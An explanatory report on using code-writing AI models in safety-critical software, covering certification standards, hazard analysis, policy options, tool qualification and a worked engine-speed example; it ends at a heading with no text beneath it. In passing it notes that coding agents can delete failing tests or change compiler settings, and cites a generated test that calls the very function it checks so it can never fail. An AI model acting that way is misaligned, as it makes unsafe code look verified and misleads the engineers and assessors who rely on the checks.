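# Using code-writing AI models in safety-critical software: evaluation, safeguards, audit logs and responsibility for checking

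## Code-writing models and the rules for safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. It controls car brakes, aircraft control surfaces, infusion pumps and chemical plants. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, also lists railways and nuclear energy among the usual fields. The company that builds the software usually has to give an authority or an assessor good evidence that it is safe before the product goes into service.

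Companies have started to write some safety-critical software with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The rules they work under predate this practice. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, dates from December 2011, when people and conventional tools wrote the code.

### What the models do

A code-generation model is a language model that writes or changes program code from instructions in ordinary language. It is trained on very large amounts of text and code, and it builds its answer by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment given everything that came before. Early products only completed lines that a programmer had begun. A coding agent runs the same kind of model in a loop, so it can read a project's files, run commands, compile the program, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. eu-LISA, the European Union agency that runs large border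 and justice databases, describes this shift from code completion to agents that carry out complex sequences of actions.

As of late 2026, an AI agent can take a paragraph of instructions, find the relevant code in a large codebase, change several files, write tests for the change and work for hours without human intervention. Engineers of embedded software, which runs inside a device and controls its hardware, are trying out such agents. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Engineers at the electronics company found that the model did much better with access to the compiler, and they were moving towards several agents working in a pipeline. The experts wanted engineers to stay in charge and did not think the tools could yet work alone on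 safety-critical code.

The work usually involves two companies. The developer organisation builds the product and uses the model, and the model provider trains or supplies the model.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO, and gives a small example of the code such a model must write. A function receives data about the engine and must check that the engine speed is between 800 and 6000 revolutions per minute. The model gets the function's name and inputs, a comment that cites the relevant requirements by number, the full text of those requirements, sometimes a diagram of the intended behaviour, and descriptions of other functions it may call. The comment also carries the label ASIL D, the strictest grade for car software. The model returns a few lines of code that stop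 if the data are missing and record an error if the speed is outside that range.

### AI as author and AI as component

An AI model wrote the engine-speed check, but only the compiled code runs in the car. That code is ordinary software. Anyone with the source can read it, and the same input gives the same output every time. By contrast, a neural network that uses camera images to decide whether to brake runs in the vehicle as a component, and no line of code states the rule by which it tells a pedestrian from a shadow.

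When an AI model is a component of the system, engineers have to show that its learned behaviour is reliable in situations nobody tested. If a model only wrote the code, they have to show that the usual evidence for ordinary code is still convincing. Official documents about "AI in safety-critical systems" often deal only with components, so their rules may not apply to AI-written code.

Surveys can cause the same confusion. In Perforce's *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026), 71% of respondents were "implementing AI in their vehicles". Perforce, which sells software development tools, collected 466 responses from automotive professionals between September and December 2025. The wording suggests AI in the product, and the figure doesn't show how many of these respondents' companies let a model write code.

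### How safety-critical software gains approval

Engineers begin the process by listing the hazards, working out which failures could lead to each one, and judging how bad the result would be. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions, inside or outside a system, that could cause harm. For example, if other software in the car uses the engine speed to decide how much torque to allow, a check that lets a wrong value through could contribute to unwanted acceleration.

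That judgement sets the integrity level, which determines how strict the development must be. In European aviation, the reference is *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on airborne software from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. It accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to show compliance. The safety assessment of the whole system assigns the software a minimum level according to the severity of the failures it could cause.

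Next, engineers write down what the software must do, and programmers write code to meet those requirements. Traceability means recorded links from each requirement to the code that meets it and the tests that check it. At AUMOVIO, the comment above a function cites requirement numbers, while the requirement texts are stored in a separate database. Zinovyeva and colleagues write that code in this field must both work and be attributable to a specific requirement, and that this link makes review and certification possible.

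Verification checks that the software meets its written requirements. It includes human review, tests, and static analysis, which examines code automatically without running it. Static analysis tools can look for breaches of coding rules such as MISRA, a widely used set of guidelines for avoiding risky constructs in C and C++. Validation checks that the requirements and the product suit the real use. For the engine-speed check, a test that feeds in 799 and 6001 and expects an error each time verifies the function. But a starter motor turns an engine at only a few hundred rpm, so a correct function would report an error at every start unless another part of the system allows for it. Verification can't find this problem because the function meets its written requirement.

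The last step is assessment, in which someone outside the project examines the evidence. Under the EASA document, the applicant submits a specified set of records and makes the rest available on request. The applicant remains responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing the records.

Each field has its own standard and its own scale of grades.

| Standard | Field | Grades, lowest to highest | What the top grade means |
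|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft | Level E to Level A | Failure could cause or contribute to a catastrophe, typically the loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | QM (ordinary quality management), then ASIL A to ASIL D | Failure could cause life-threatening or fatal injury, in a common driving situation, with little chance for the driver to regain control |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Class A to Class C | Failure could lead to death or serious injury |
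| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | For a safety function in continuous use, fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours |

ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level, and SIL for safety integrity level. The letter A marks the strictest grade for aircraft software (Level A) but the mildest for medical device software (Class A). The grades also do not convert exactly, because those in ISO 26262 take into account how often a dangerous situation arises and whether the driver can cope with it, while those in DO-178C are based on the severity of the failure. Some organisations have their own scales, such as the one in NASA's software engineering requirements (NASA, 2022), which runs from Class A, for spacecraft that carry people, down to Class F, for office and business systems.

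A higher grade requires more work and more evidence. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A software and 26 for Level D, and the applicant has to satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

### Why approval rests on the process as well as the product

Only very small functions can be tested thoroughly enough to ignore how they were written. If a function's only input is engine speed as a 16-bit number, a computer can quickly test all 65,536 possible values. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, and the behavior of real control software also depends on what happened earlier.

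Testing for a long time without a failure does not solve this problem. Aviation rules aim to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft system below roughly one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹, a team needs to test for long enough that this chance falls to 0.05 when λ equals 10⁻⁹. That takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs in parallel would still need 340 years, and in principle any change to the code restarts the count.

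So the standards also call for evidence about how people made the software. DO-178C consists of objectives, activities that can meet them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been met. NASA likewise wants assurance that processes and procedures, as well as products, conform to the requirements. This evidence is indirect, but it matters because a disciplined process should leave fewer faults, including faults that no test would have triggered. Confidence in that link comes from long experience with code written by human programmers and conventional tools.

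Zinovyeva and colleagues trace automatic code generation in the car industry to the late 1980s and 1990s, when generators worked by fixed rules. Such a generator can turn the same diagram into the same code every time, and engineers can examine its rules. That makes it a natural candidate for tool qualification, which is evidence that engineers can rely on a development tool for a stated use without checking all of its output.

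A language model fits this pattern badly. Sun and Staron point out that its output can vary from run to run and from one model version to the next, whereas the traditional pipeline assumes that fixed requirements and tools produce code in a stable, auditable way. If asked twice to write the engine-speed check, a model might write one check that accepts exactly 800 rpm and another that rejects it. An assessor cannot find out why by inspecting the model. The model can explain its code if asked, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the code.

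Human programmers also vary, so the standards assess the work rather than the programmer. If every requirement has corresponding code, every line has been reviewed and every test has passed, it arguably makes little difference who wrote the code. This is a good argument for what the direct checks cover, but a weaker one for what assessors take on trust. Reviewers can ask a colleague how they interpreted a requirement, and they have years of practice with the mistakes people make. It is less clear that the same habits will catch a model's mistakes.

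The checks may also repeat the author's mistake. Suppose a requirement is meant to allow 800 rpm, but a model interprets it as excluding that value and writes code that returns an error at 800. If the same model then writes the tests, it may well write one that expects that error, and the test will pass. This is a common-cause error, a single mistake that defeats several checks because they share its source. People make such errors too, which is one reason for independence, the rule that whoever checks a piece of work must not have produced it or report to those who did.

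Under the EASA document, companies with development processes based on the previous standard, DO-178B, may keep using them for new software on several conditions, including that the development environment has not changed significantly. A company that starts using a model to write part of its source code would probably struggle to meet that condition.

### How widely developers use these tools

Most of the figures come from companies that sell testing or security products, and they cover embedded software in general, which includes doorbells as well as brakes. The largest of the embedded surveys is from Black Duck (2025), a seller of application security tools. The polling firm Censuswide questioned 785 development and security professionals for it in June 2025, and 89.3% of organisations were using AI coding assistants. (A separate figure from the same survey, 96.1%, is for organisations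 that put open-source AI models into their products, which is AI as component.)

Some of that use breaks the organisations' own rules. According to Black Duck, a quarter of the organisations prohibited coding assistants, and 75% of those admitted that their developers used them anyway. This is consistent with the other figures, because if only about 11% of organisations do not use the tools and 25% forbid them, at least one in seven must forbid them and still have developers who use them. A ban is therefore poor evidence that a codebase contains no AI-written code.

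RunSafe Security (2025), which sells protection for embedded systems, surveyed more than 200 professionals in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany who work on critical infrastructure. It found that 80.5% currently use AI tools in embedded development and that 83.5% have deployed AI-generated code to production systems. The second figure may be higher because some respondents answered for past projects or for their whole company, but the mismatch means both figures should be treated as approximate. *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development*, Help Net Security's trade-press account of the survey, notes that the production figure includes companies that have deployed AI-generated code only in limited cases. Nearly half of respondents reported AI-generated code across multiple systems. Testing and validation was the most common use, at 28%, ahead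 of code generation at 19%.

The numbers are similar or higher for software development as a whole. JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work in January 2026. A Black Duck survey of 831 software engineers and operations staff in March 2026 put the use of coding assistants at 97%, and about four in ten respondents relied on them for at least half of new development. Agents are less common, but their use is growing fast. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents, who included architects and executives, used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier.

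None of these surveys separates code at the highest integrity levels from the rest, but the available evidence suggests slower uptake there. VDC Research's *AI Copilots & Code Generation for the IoT*, which drew on a survey of 600 engineers, found that embedded companies had lagged behind ordinary business software in adopting these tools. It predicted that near-term adoption would be strongest outside safety-critical products, and that safety-critical companies would follow as standards bodies settled their guidance on AI-generated code. Adoption may be slower still in medical devices. In a poll commissioned by Propel Software, only 24% of medical device respondents reported using AI in product operations, the lowest share of the four industries surveyed, though the question was not specifically about writing code.

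The AUMOVIO trial examined regulated work more directly, but it was very small. Nine developers used the assistant for two weeks on active production projects, and they reported using the code-checking tool the most.

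## Deciding which code a model may write

A developer organisation that wants to use a code-generation model should decide in writing which work the model may do before anyone starts. Setting limits afterwards is harder because generated code looks like any other code, so engineers who want to keep it out of a brake controller must first find out where it already is. Developers are also more likely to respect a limit if they know the reason for it, and the Black Duck figures on forbidden assistants suggest that a ban alone achieves little.

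The usual way to decide which code a model may write is a hazard analysis. Safety engineers normally apply it to a product, but here they apply it to how people and tools write the product's software.

### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, OpenAI's assessment of Codex, a GPT model that the company had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex suggested code from a description or unfinished code, either in the GitHub Copilot assistant or through an API, which let other programs call the model.

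Hazard analysis usually starts with a system that engineers already know can fail in particular ways. Nobody knew how Codex could fail, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex coped with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It never produced correct code for tasks that required parallel processes to synchronise, and a single word in the request could affect whether the answer was right.

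The team then listed hazards and rated each one's severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two ratings together form a risk index. If a hazard is rated 2B, it is unacceptable and operations must stop. If it is rated 2C, senior managers decide whether to accept it, and if it is rated 4C, it needs no review.

One of the worked entries concerns a programmer whose code already contains a bug. Codex tended to continue such code with further defects, a hazard that Khlaaf and colleagues rated 2B. They proposed static analysis, extra training against malicious suggestions and clear documentation of the model's limits, and estimated that these would lower the rating to 2C. The estimate is a judgement, and they wrote that how far each control lowers the risk was still an open question.

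Another outdated entry covers people who use the model to build aerospace or weapons systems that they could not build otherwise. The team rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only handle small, tightly specified problems. Today's coding agents are not limited to such problems, so the reason for rating it improbable no longer holds.

For safety-critical projects, the most relevant hazards on OpenAI's list were insecure code, code that looks right but does something else, and over-reliance, which the team nicknamed "falling asleep at the wheel". *Rethinking Autonomy* cites research in which GitHub Copilot produced vulnerable code in 40% of cases, across 18 types of vulnerability, though today's models are very different.

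Khlaaf and colleagues proposed safeguards that included limiting how much anyone could request, automatically analysing suggestions before users saw them, highlighting generated code, and adding a delay between requests to make people read the suggestions. They also wanted the documentation to state whether anyone had certified the system for generating safety-critical code and, if so, for which fields and on what evidence.

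Most of these safeguards assume that a person reads each suggestion and decides whether to keep it. A coding agent makes many edits between human reviews, so a short delay does little. It can also take wrong actions, such as deleting a failing test or changing a compiler setting. Because an agent reads its own earlier output, a defect it introduces in the first hour can leave it with buggy starting code in the third. However, an agent can run static analysis and fix the reported problems, which Codex could not do.

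### The analysis for a single project

OpenAI had to think about every possible user. A developer organisation knows its product, so it can be much more specific.

Deciding which code a model may write begins with listing the model's uses, of which writing code is only one. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) includes requirements, architecture, test cases, test scripts and release documents among these uses. Build scripts, which control how source code becomes the program in the device, also belong on the list.

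For each use of the model, engineers trace how a wrong output could affect the product. An error in code that goes into the product affects it most directly, but that code must also pass most of the existing checks. Tests don't ship with the product, but a weak test can miss a fault that someone else introduced. A build script can leave out a file or turn on a risky compiler optimisation without changing the source code that was reviewed.

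Errors in requirements are arguably the worst, because verification cannot find them, and they can also be hard to see. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI* (2026) reports that a model given a large automotive specification in a single prompt missed critical changes. The results were more complete and more correct when the model worked section by section, with several sampled answers and some simple language checks.

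The severity rating comes from the product's hazard analysis. If a function is graded ASIL D, a mistake in its code, tests or build settings can contribute to the same accident, so all three should have the same severity rating.

Probability is harder to assess, because no team has a defensible figure for how often a given model will make a dangerous mistake in the team's codebase. Khlaaf and colleagues took their probability scale from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, but for software that standard replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over the hardware. A team can similarly replace probability with how much the model does without a person.

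Otten and colleagues build their risk matrix this way. It combines three levels of impact with four levels of autonomy:

- At level 0 the model improves what a person has written.
- At level 1 it makes proposals, and a person approves each one.
- At level 2 it carries out defined tasks while a person monitors.
- At level 3 nobody checks the output before use.

Otten and colleagues rate a tool that suggests better wording for requirements as level 1 with medium impact, which they class as low risk because the user approves every change. They class automated derivation of test cases as medium risk, and highly autonomous work that directly affects control logic or verification results as high risk. They want high-risk work to follow a process like the one for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its stated use.

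The low rating for the requirements tool seems too lenient. A user who approves every change will see a bad rewording but not a contradiction that the tool failed to flag. In *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE on language models across the engineering lifecycle, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses by the observability of the model's output as well as by impact and autonomy, so a team can treat an omission more strictly than a visible mistake. They also warn that engineers may rely on these tools too much or reject them without good reason.

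The team then chooses a control for each hazard and records the remaining risk and who accepted it. Some controls have to address the people using the tool. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025) applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts, and found key risks both in the tool's behaviour and in how engineers work with it. It recommends training engineers as well as validating the output.

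### NASA's rule on generated code

NASA has required a written decision of this kind since before language models could write useful code. *SWE-146* requires the project manager to define an approach to automatically generated source code and lists seven items it must cover. The wording has not changed since revision C of NASA's software requirements. The current edition, revision D, took effect in March 2022 and is due to expire on 8 March 2027.

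The rule was written for a different kind of code generator. NASA's guidance on an earlier revision describes generated software as the result of translating a "model" of the system's behaviour into code, where "model" means something like a precise diagram. Some of the seven items fit a language model better than others.

| What the approach must cover | Fit with a language model |
|---|---|
| Validation and verification of the generator | Poor. A team can test the model on its own tasks, but cannot confirm correct operation in general |
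| Configuration management of the generator and its data | Partial. A team can record the version and settings, but a provider may change or withdraw a hosted model |
| Limits and allowable scope of use | Good |
| Verification and validation of the code, by the same standards and processes as handwritten code | Good, if those processes also catch a model's mistakes |
| Actual use compared with planned use | Good, but only if developers label generated code |
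| Rules for manual changes | Needs rewriting, because people routinely edit a language model's output |
| Configuration management of input, output and changes | Good, and more important than before |

The last two items show how much NASA's guidance depended on repeatable output. It described fully generated code as disposable because a team could always produce it again from the diagram, and noted that projects typically did not keep such code under configuration management. A language model's output varies, so leaving its code out of configuration management would be a serious mistake. The team has to keep the exact code it verified, and verify a function again whenever the model regenerates it.

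Even older generators caused trouble when projects used them carelessly. NASA warns in its lessons-learned database that the Matrix X generator could cause serious problems in International Space Station software if teams skipped unit-level checks or did not control the versions of the tool and the code it generated. Editing that code by hand could make these problems worse.

NASA suggests four considerations for deciding which code to generate: how safety-critical the code is, how complex it is, how easily the team can separate generated from handwritten code, and whether generation saves anything after all costs are counted. These apply unchanged to language models.

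NASA's newer advice is more restrictive but less clear about code generation. *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in NASA's software engineering handbook, recommends that projects limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. Most of the advice is about AI as a component, including how to deal with drifting input data and monitor a system's outputs in operation. But NASA lists SWE-146 among the requirements that the topic extends, without explaining how. A project manager who wants a model to write flight software should probably assume that the limit applies and seek approval.

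### Four possible policies

The strictest policy is to ban AI-generated code. The US Department of Defense (DoD) does this for software tied to life, safety or weapons in its draft *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*. Generative AI may help review logs, documentation and human-written code, but may not generate executable logic. A ban is easy to state and avoids a source of error that nobody can yet measure well, but it is hard to enforce. Developers who use a forbidden assistant have a strong incentive not to label the generated code, and unlabeled code misses the extra checks the team would otherwise have applied.

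A milder policy allows models to write only low-criticality code. DoD considers boilerplate, test scaffolding and infrastructure scripts suitable, with human review. The policy limits the harm from a mistake and lets a team gain experience. But low-criticality code must also be isolated in the running system, because a function that shares memory with a brake controller can overwrite the controller's data. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that nonconforming code can spread through reuse, and a helper function written for a diagnostic tool may end up in more critical software. Tests and scripts need particular care, since even a short, repetitive script is not low-criticality if it builds ASIL D software.

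A third policy allows a model to write any code as long as the team verifies it fully. This is closest to existing practice. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (2026) argues that safety-critical industries already accept tools whose inner workings nobody has certified, if qualified people verify the outputs within an approved process. Similarly, NASA requires model-written code to meet the same standards as handwritten code.

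The argument depends on how well the checks find a model's mistakes. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn of common-cause errors when the generator and the checker come from the same model family. A model can also write code much faster than people can review it. Verification then becomes the bottleneck, and the time saved may be small unless the team relaxes its review standards, which would mean abandoning this policy.

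The fourth option is to put generated code behind a simple runtime monitor, built by a separate team, that can force the system into a safe state. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes this as letting an advanced controller that is hard to verify run only while a trusted module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works even when nobody can inspect the advanced controller.

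This approach is attractive because engineers can concentrate their strongest evidence on a small piece of code. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that the safety case should attach to the gate rather than the untrusted part behind it, so that a team can replace that part without repeating the argument. But it also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions for this. Both works deal with AI as a system component, which is a harder case than AI-generated code.

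A related provision in ISO 26262 lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. In one permitted split, the monitor must meet the full ASIL D requirement, while the other element needs only ordinary quality management.

However, a monitor needs a safe state to switch to. A car can usually reduce engine torque and roll to a stop, but an aircraft cannot simply switch off its flight controls. A monitor that trips too easily also creates a hazard. The monitor protects only against the hazards its designers thought of, and if it reads the same faulty sensor as the main code, both will be wrong.

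The monitor must also be correct. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to show this for monitors built with Copilot, a framework unrelated to GitHub Copilot. The framework translates a short, high-level description into a monitor in C. A companion tool then generates a proof that, for the same inputs, the compiled monitor gives the same outputs as the description and can crash only where the description would.

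For high-integrity software, full verification looks like the best default, with a monitor added wherever a simple safe state exists. A ban still makes sense for some tasks. Changing an approved requirement is the clearest case, because no later check of the code would reveal a mistake in the requirement.

### The engine-speed check

The example from Zinovyeva and colleagues shows what such an analysis can find in about thirty lines. The ASIL D function, ValidateEngineParameters, must check that engine speed is between 800 and 6000 rpm "during normal operation". It must also monitor coolant temperature and trigger protective measures above 110 degrees Celsius.

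The paper also includes a sample implementation, which is a training target for the model. The paper does not describe the rest of the car, so the effects below are based on the assumptions that another function uses the result to decide how much torque to allow and that overheating protection depends on the reported error.

| Wrong behaviour | Cause | Assumed effect in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a speed outside the range | A wrong comparison or unit | Too much torque, unwanted acceleration |
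| Rejects exactly 800 or 6000 rpm | The programmer or model treats the limits as excluded | Sudden loss of power |
| Reports a speed fault but not overheating | The function stops as soon as the speed check fails | Engine protection starts late or not at all |
| Accepts a temperature that is "not a number" | In C, the test "greater than 110" is false for this special value | A failed sensor looks like a cool engine |
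| Briefly shows "valid" before the checks finish | The code sets the result to valid at the start | A parallel task acts on unchecked data |

The sample implementation handles the speed limits correctly but has all of the last three weaknesses. Whether they matter depends on the surrounding software. The overheating weakness comes from the specification. The accompanying diagram reaches the temperature check only if the speed is valid, but the temperature requirement has no such condition. A model could follow either one and produce code that a reviewer might reasonably approve.

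The words "during normal operation" may well exclude starting the engine. But the function receives only speed, temperature and pressure, none of which directly indicates whether the engine is starting.

The model could reasonably draft the body of this function at level 1, with an engineer approving each change. Before it does, the engineer responsible for the requirements must decide whether the temperature check still runs after a speed fault, what counts as a valid reading and which part of the software handles starting. The model may not change the requirements or the build settings. A person writes the tests at the limits directly from the requirement, and the finished code goes through the full ASIL D process.

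A separate monitor for this function would make little sense, because it would contain almost the same comparisons as the function. A monitor would be more useful one level up, where it could compare the engine's torque with what the driver is asking for and cut the fuel if they don't match. Assuming the car has such a monitor, the main remaining risk is a misreading that the model and the reviewer share. The team should record that risk and revisit the decision whenever the model version or the requirements change.

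The model will probably save very little time on a function this small. An engineer who has settled those questions could write the code in a few minutes, and verifying it takes just as long whether the engineer or the model wrote it.

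## When the model must be qualified as a tool, and when checking its output is enough

If verification takes just as long when a model writes the code, a team can save much time only by checking less. Engineers already check less when they use a compiler. Hardly anyone reads the machine code it produces, although a compiler bug could turn a correct speed check into a wrong one. Safety standards allow a team to rely on a tool in this way if the team has qualified it for that use. Otherwise, the team has to verify the tool's output.

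Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, quotes a version of this rule from the railway standard EN 50128. When a tool replaces manual work, a team can show that the output is sound by taking the same steps it would take if a person had done the work. Bagnara, a professor at the University of Parma and an executive at a company that sells code checkers, stresses that qualification always concerns a specific use. For example, a compiler needs little or no qualification if people verify its assembly code by hand, while a MISRA checker needs more than usual if a team relies on it to justify dropping some tests.

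### The ISO 26262 method

Under the car standard, teams classify each use of a tool by its impact and by the chance of catching its errors. They do not have to qualify every tool.

Tool impact (TI) is TI2 if a malfunction of the tool could put an error into a safety-related part of the product or let an existing error through, and TI1 if it could do neither. Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues add in *ISO 26262* that a team that is unsure must choose TI2. Tool error detection (TD) is the team's confidence that the rest of its process will prevent or detect the tool's errors. TI and TD together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

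| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: low or unknown confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: possible impact** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The TCL is the confidence the team needs to have in the tool, so a high level doesn't mean the tool is good. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* explains that the team then should not rely on the tool's correctness and has to check everything it produces, which can cost more than qualification if the checking is manual. Validas sells qualification services, but this point is fair for a model that writes code faster than people can review it.

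The team must qualify the tool at TCL2 and TCL3. ISO 26262 offers four methods, and a summary by the compiler maker TASKING lists how strongly the standard recommends each.

| Method | What it requires | ASIL A and B, and ASIL C at TCL2 | ASIL C at TCL3, and ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | Systematic records of how the tool behaved in comparable earlier use | Highly recommended | Recommended |
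| Evaluation of the tool's development process | Evidence of how the supplier built the tool | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| Validation of the tool | Tests against the tool's specification, in the team's own environment and configuration | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Development to a safety standard | A supplier that built the tool as if it were safety-related software | Recommended | Highly recommended |

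A good track record therefore counts for more in a low-grade function than in the ASIL D engine-speed check.

Teams can often avoid qualification by changing their process. Slotosch and colleagues analysed a real chain of 37 tools for automotive software, with 136 distinct uses. For each use, they listed what could go wrong and looked for a check to detect the error or a restriction to prevent it. At first, 11 tools would have needed qualification. Extra measures, many as simple as inspecting a log of compiler calls, brought ten of them to TCL1. The analysis took an average of two days per tool, and the team assumed that qualification would take at least ten.

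### The rules for aircraft and industrial equipment

Under DO-178C, a tool must be qualified if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires, and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard specifies. *AMC 20-115D* accepts this rule along with DO-330, a companion standard with its own objectives and records for tools.

If a tool does need qualification, the team applies one of three criteria:

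- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 applies if the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the team also uses its results to justify dropping or reducing other work.
- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could miss an error but the team uses its results only for the step it automates.

The criterion and the software level together give the tool qualification level (TQL).

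| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 is the strictest level and requires roughly the same rigour as Level A software. Slotosch and colleagues point out that, unlike in ISO 26262, the level does not depend on whether other steps would catch the tool's errors. Full verification of the output removes the need for qualification, but partial verification does not lower the TQL.

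IEC 61508 classifies each tool by what it does. A T1 tool cannot affect the executable code, a T2 tool can miss errors but not create them, and a T3 tool contributes to the executable code directly or indirectly. A model that writes source code is T3. The 2010 edition asks for evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, but if that evidence is unavailable, it accepts effective measures to control failures the tool's faults could cause in the running system. Slotosch and colleagues' claim that there is no way to avoid qualifying T3 tools is therefore slightly too strong. According to Analog Devices' *Desirable properties of software*, a new edition of the standard is expected in late 2026 or early 2027.

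### Classifying the engine-speed check twice

Suppose a model drafts the body of ValidateEngineParameters. Any error in its output would be an error in an ASIL D function, so the tool impact is TI2 however the team works. The detection level depends on how the team then checks the draft.

In a careful workflow, one engineer writes the tests by hand from the requirements, and another, who did not prompt the model, reviews the code. The team then lists the possible errors and matches each one to a measure against it. Tests at 799, 800, 6000 and 6001 rpm will catch a wrong comparison, and they will also catch a misread limit if the tester did not take their interpretation of the requirement from the model.

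Other errors are harder to cover. A test will expose the "not a number" temperature problem only if someone thinks of trying that value. If the function briefly shows "valid" before it has finished checking, a test that reads the result after the function returns cannot detect the error. In the method that Slotosch and colleagues use, the error with the weakest detection sets the level for the whole tool, so this one gap could put the model at TCL3 however good the other checks are. The team could close it with a restriction, such as allowing the function to write its result only once, at the end, and a static analysis rule to enforce this. Once every error on the list is covered, the team can defend TD1, which gives TCL1, and the model needs no qualification.

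In a careless workflow, the model writes both the function and its tests, the tests pass, and a developer glances at the change and merges it. The tests may rest on the same misreading of the requirements as the function, or they may test nothing. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example in which a generated test for a temperature function gets its expected answer by calling that same function, so it can never fail. Nobody can say how likely a glance is to catch the remaining errors, and unknown confidence means TD3, which results in TCL3.

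| Standard | Full, independent verification | Merged after a glance |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2, TD1, TCL1: no qualification | TI2, TD3, TCL3: the team has to qualify the model |
| DO-178C, if the function were Level A | No qualification | Criterion 1, TQL-1 |
| IEC 61508 | T3: evidence about the tool, or control of its faults | T3: the same |

The model is the same in both columns, and a better one would not change the classification, because neither TI nor TD measures how often a tool makes mistakes. Qualifying the model would not fully fix the careless workflow, since ISO 26262 requires teams to verify ASIL D code even when a person wrote it.

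### Why conventional generators qualify and hosted models do not

Companies qualify tools that write code. SCADE KCG, which turns control diagrams into C, is qualified for the most critical aircraft software, and projects that use it can skip much of the review of the generated code. Urribarri (2025), in *LLVM in the Automotive Industry*, reports that many vendors have privately qualified compilers based on LLVM, a large open-source collection of compiler components.

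Wendi Urribarri, a safety engineer at Toyota's software company Woven, says that before a team can evaluate a tool, it has to establish details including the tool's intended uses, inputs and outputs, configuration options, behaviour under abnormal conditions, known issues with their workarounds, and versions. This is hard even for LLVM, because the software is large and keeps changing, and its quality records are less structured than an assessor would want.

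One great advantage of a compiler is that a published language standard defines what it should do. Bagnara describes how testers trace each test back to that standard, and estimates that a good test suite needs tens of thousands of tests. The user must then validate the compiler in the exact configuration used for production, because changing a single option can undermine the evidence. The 1999 version of C leaves 112 behaviours for each compiler to define, and with at least two choices for each, the language has more than 5 × 10³³ possible variants.

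The C standard defines what a program means, but no specification defines the correct output for every request to a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's computers. A tester can judge whether a particular answer meets a particular request, but without a specification, nobody can say when the tests have covered the tool's intended behaviour.

Another obstacle is that the model's output varies. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors mathematically, attributes the variation to random sampling, the way providers batch requests, and unannounced model updates. It argues that a certificate of correctness means little if the tool cannot reproduce it on demand, so the problem matters most when a model does the checking.

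Updates are a bigger problem for qualification. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) says that standards require each new tool version to be requalified, which is slow and expensive for models that change so quickly. The aviation rules are somewhat milder, at least for tools qualified under the previous standard. EASA asks the applicant to analyse the impact of a change to the tool or its environment before deciding what to redo. But a developer organisation cannot do this analysis for a hosted model unless the provider discloses that the model has changed and how.

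The developer organisation can also find out little about how the provider built the model. Two of the four ISO 26262 methods depend on the supplier's development process, and it is unclear what training a language model to a safety standard would involve. Seres concluded in September 2025 that qualification under DO-330 was "currently not feasible for LLMs" and recommended tracing all AI-generated material and tracking its review status instead. Seres's company, Astra Labs, sells a product for this kind of work, but the assessment of DO-330 is consistent with the obstacles above.

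### Could a fixed local model be qualified for a narrow task?

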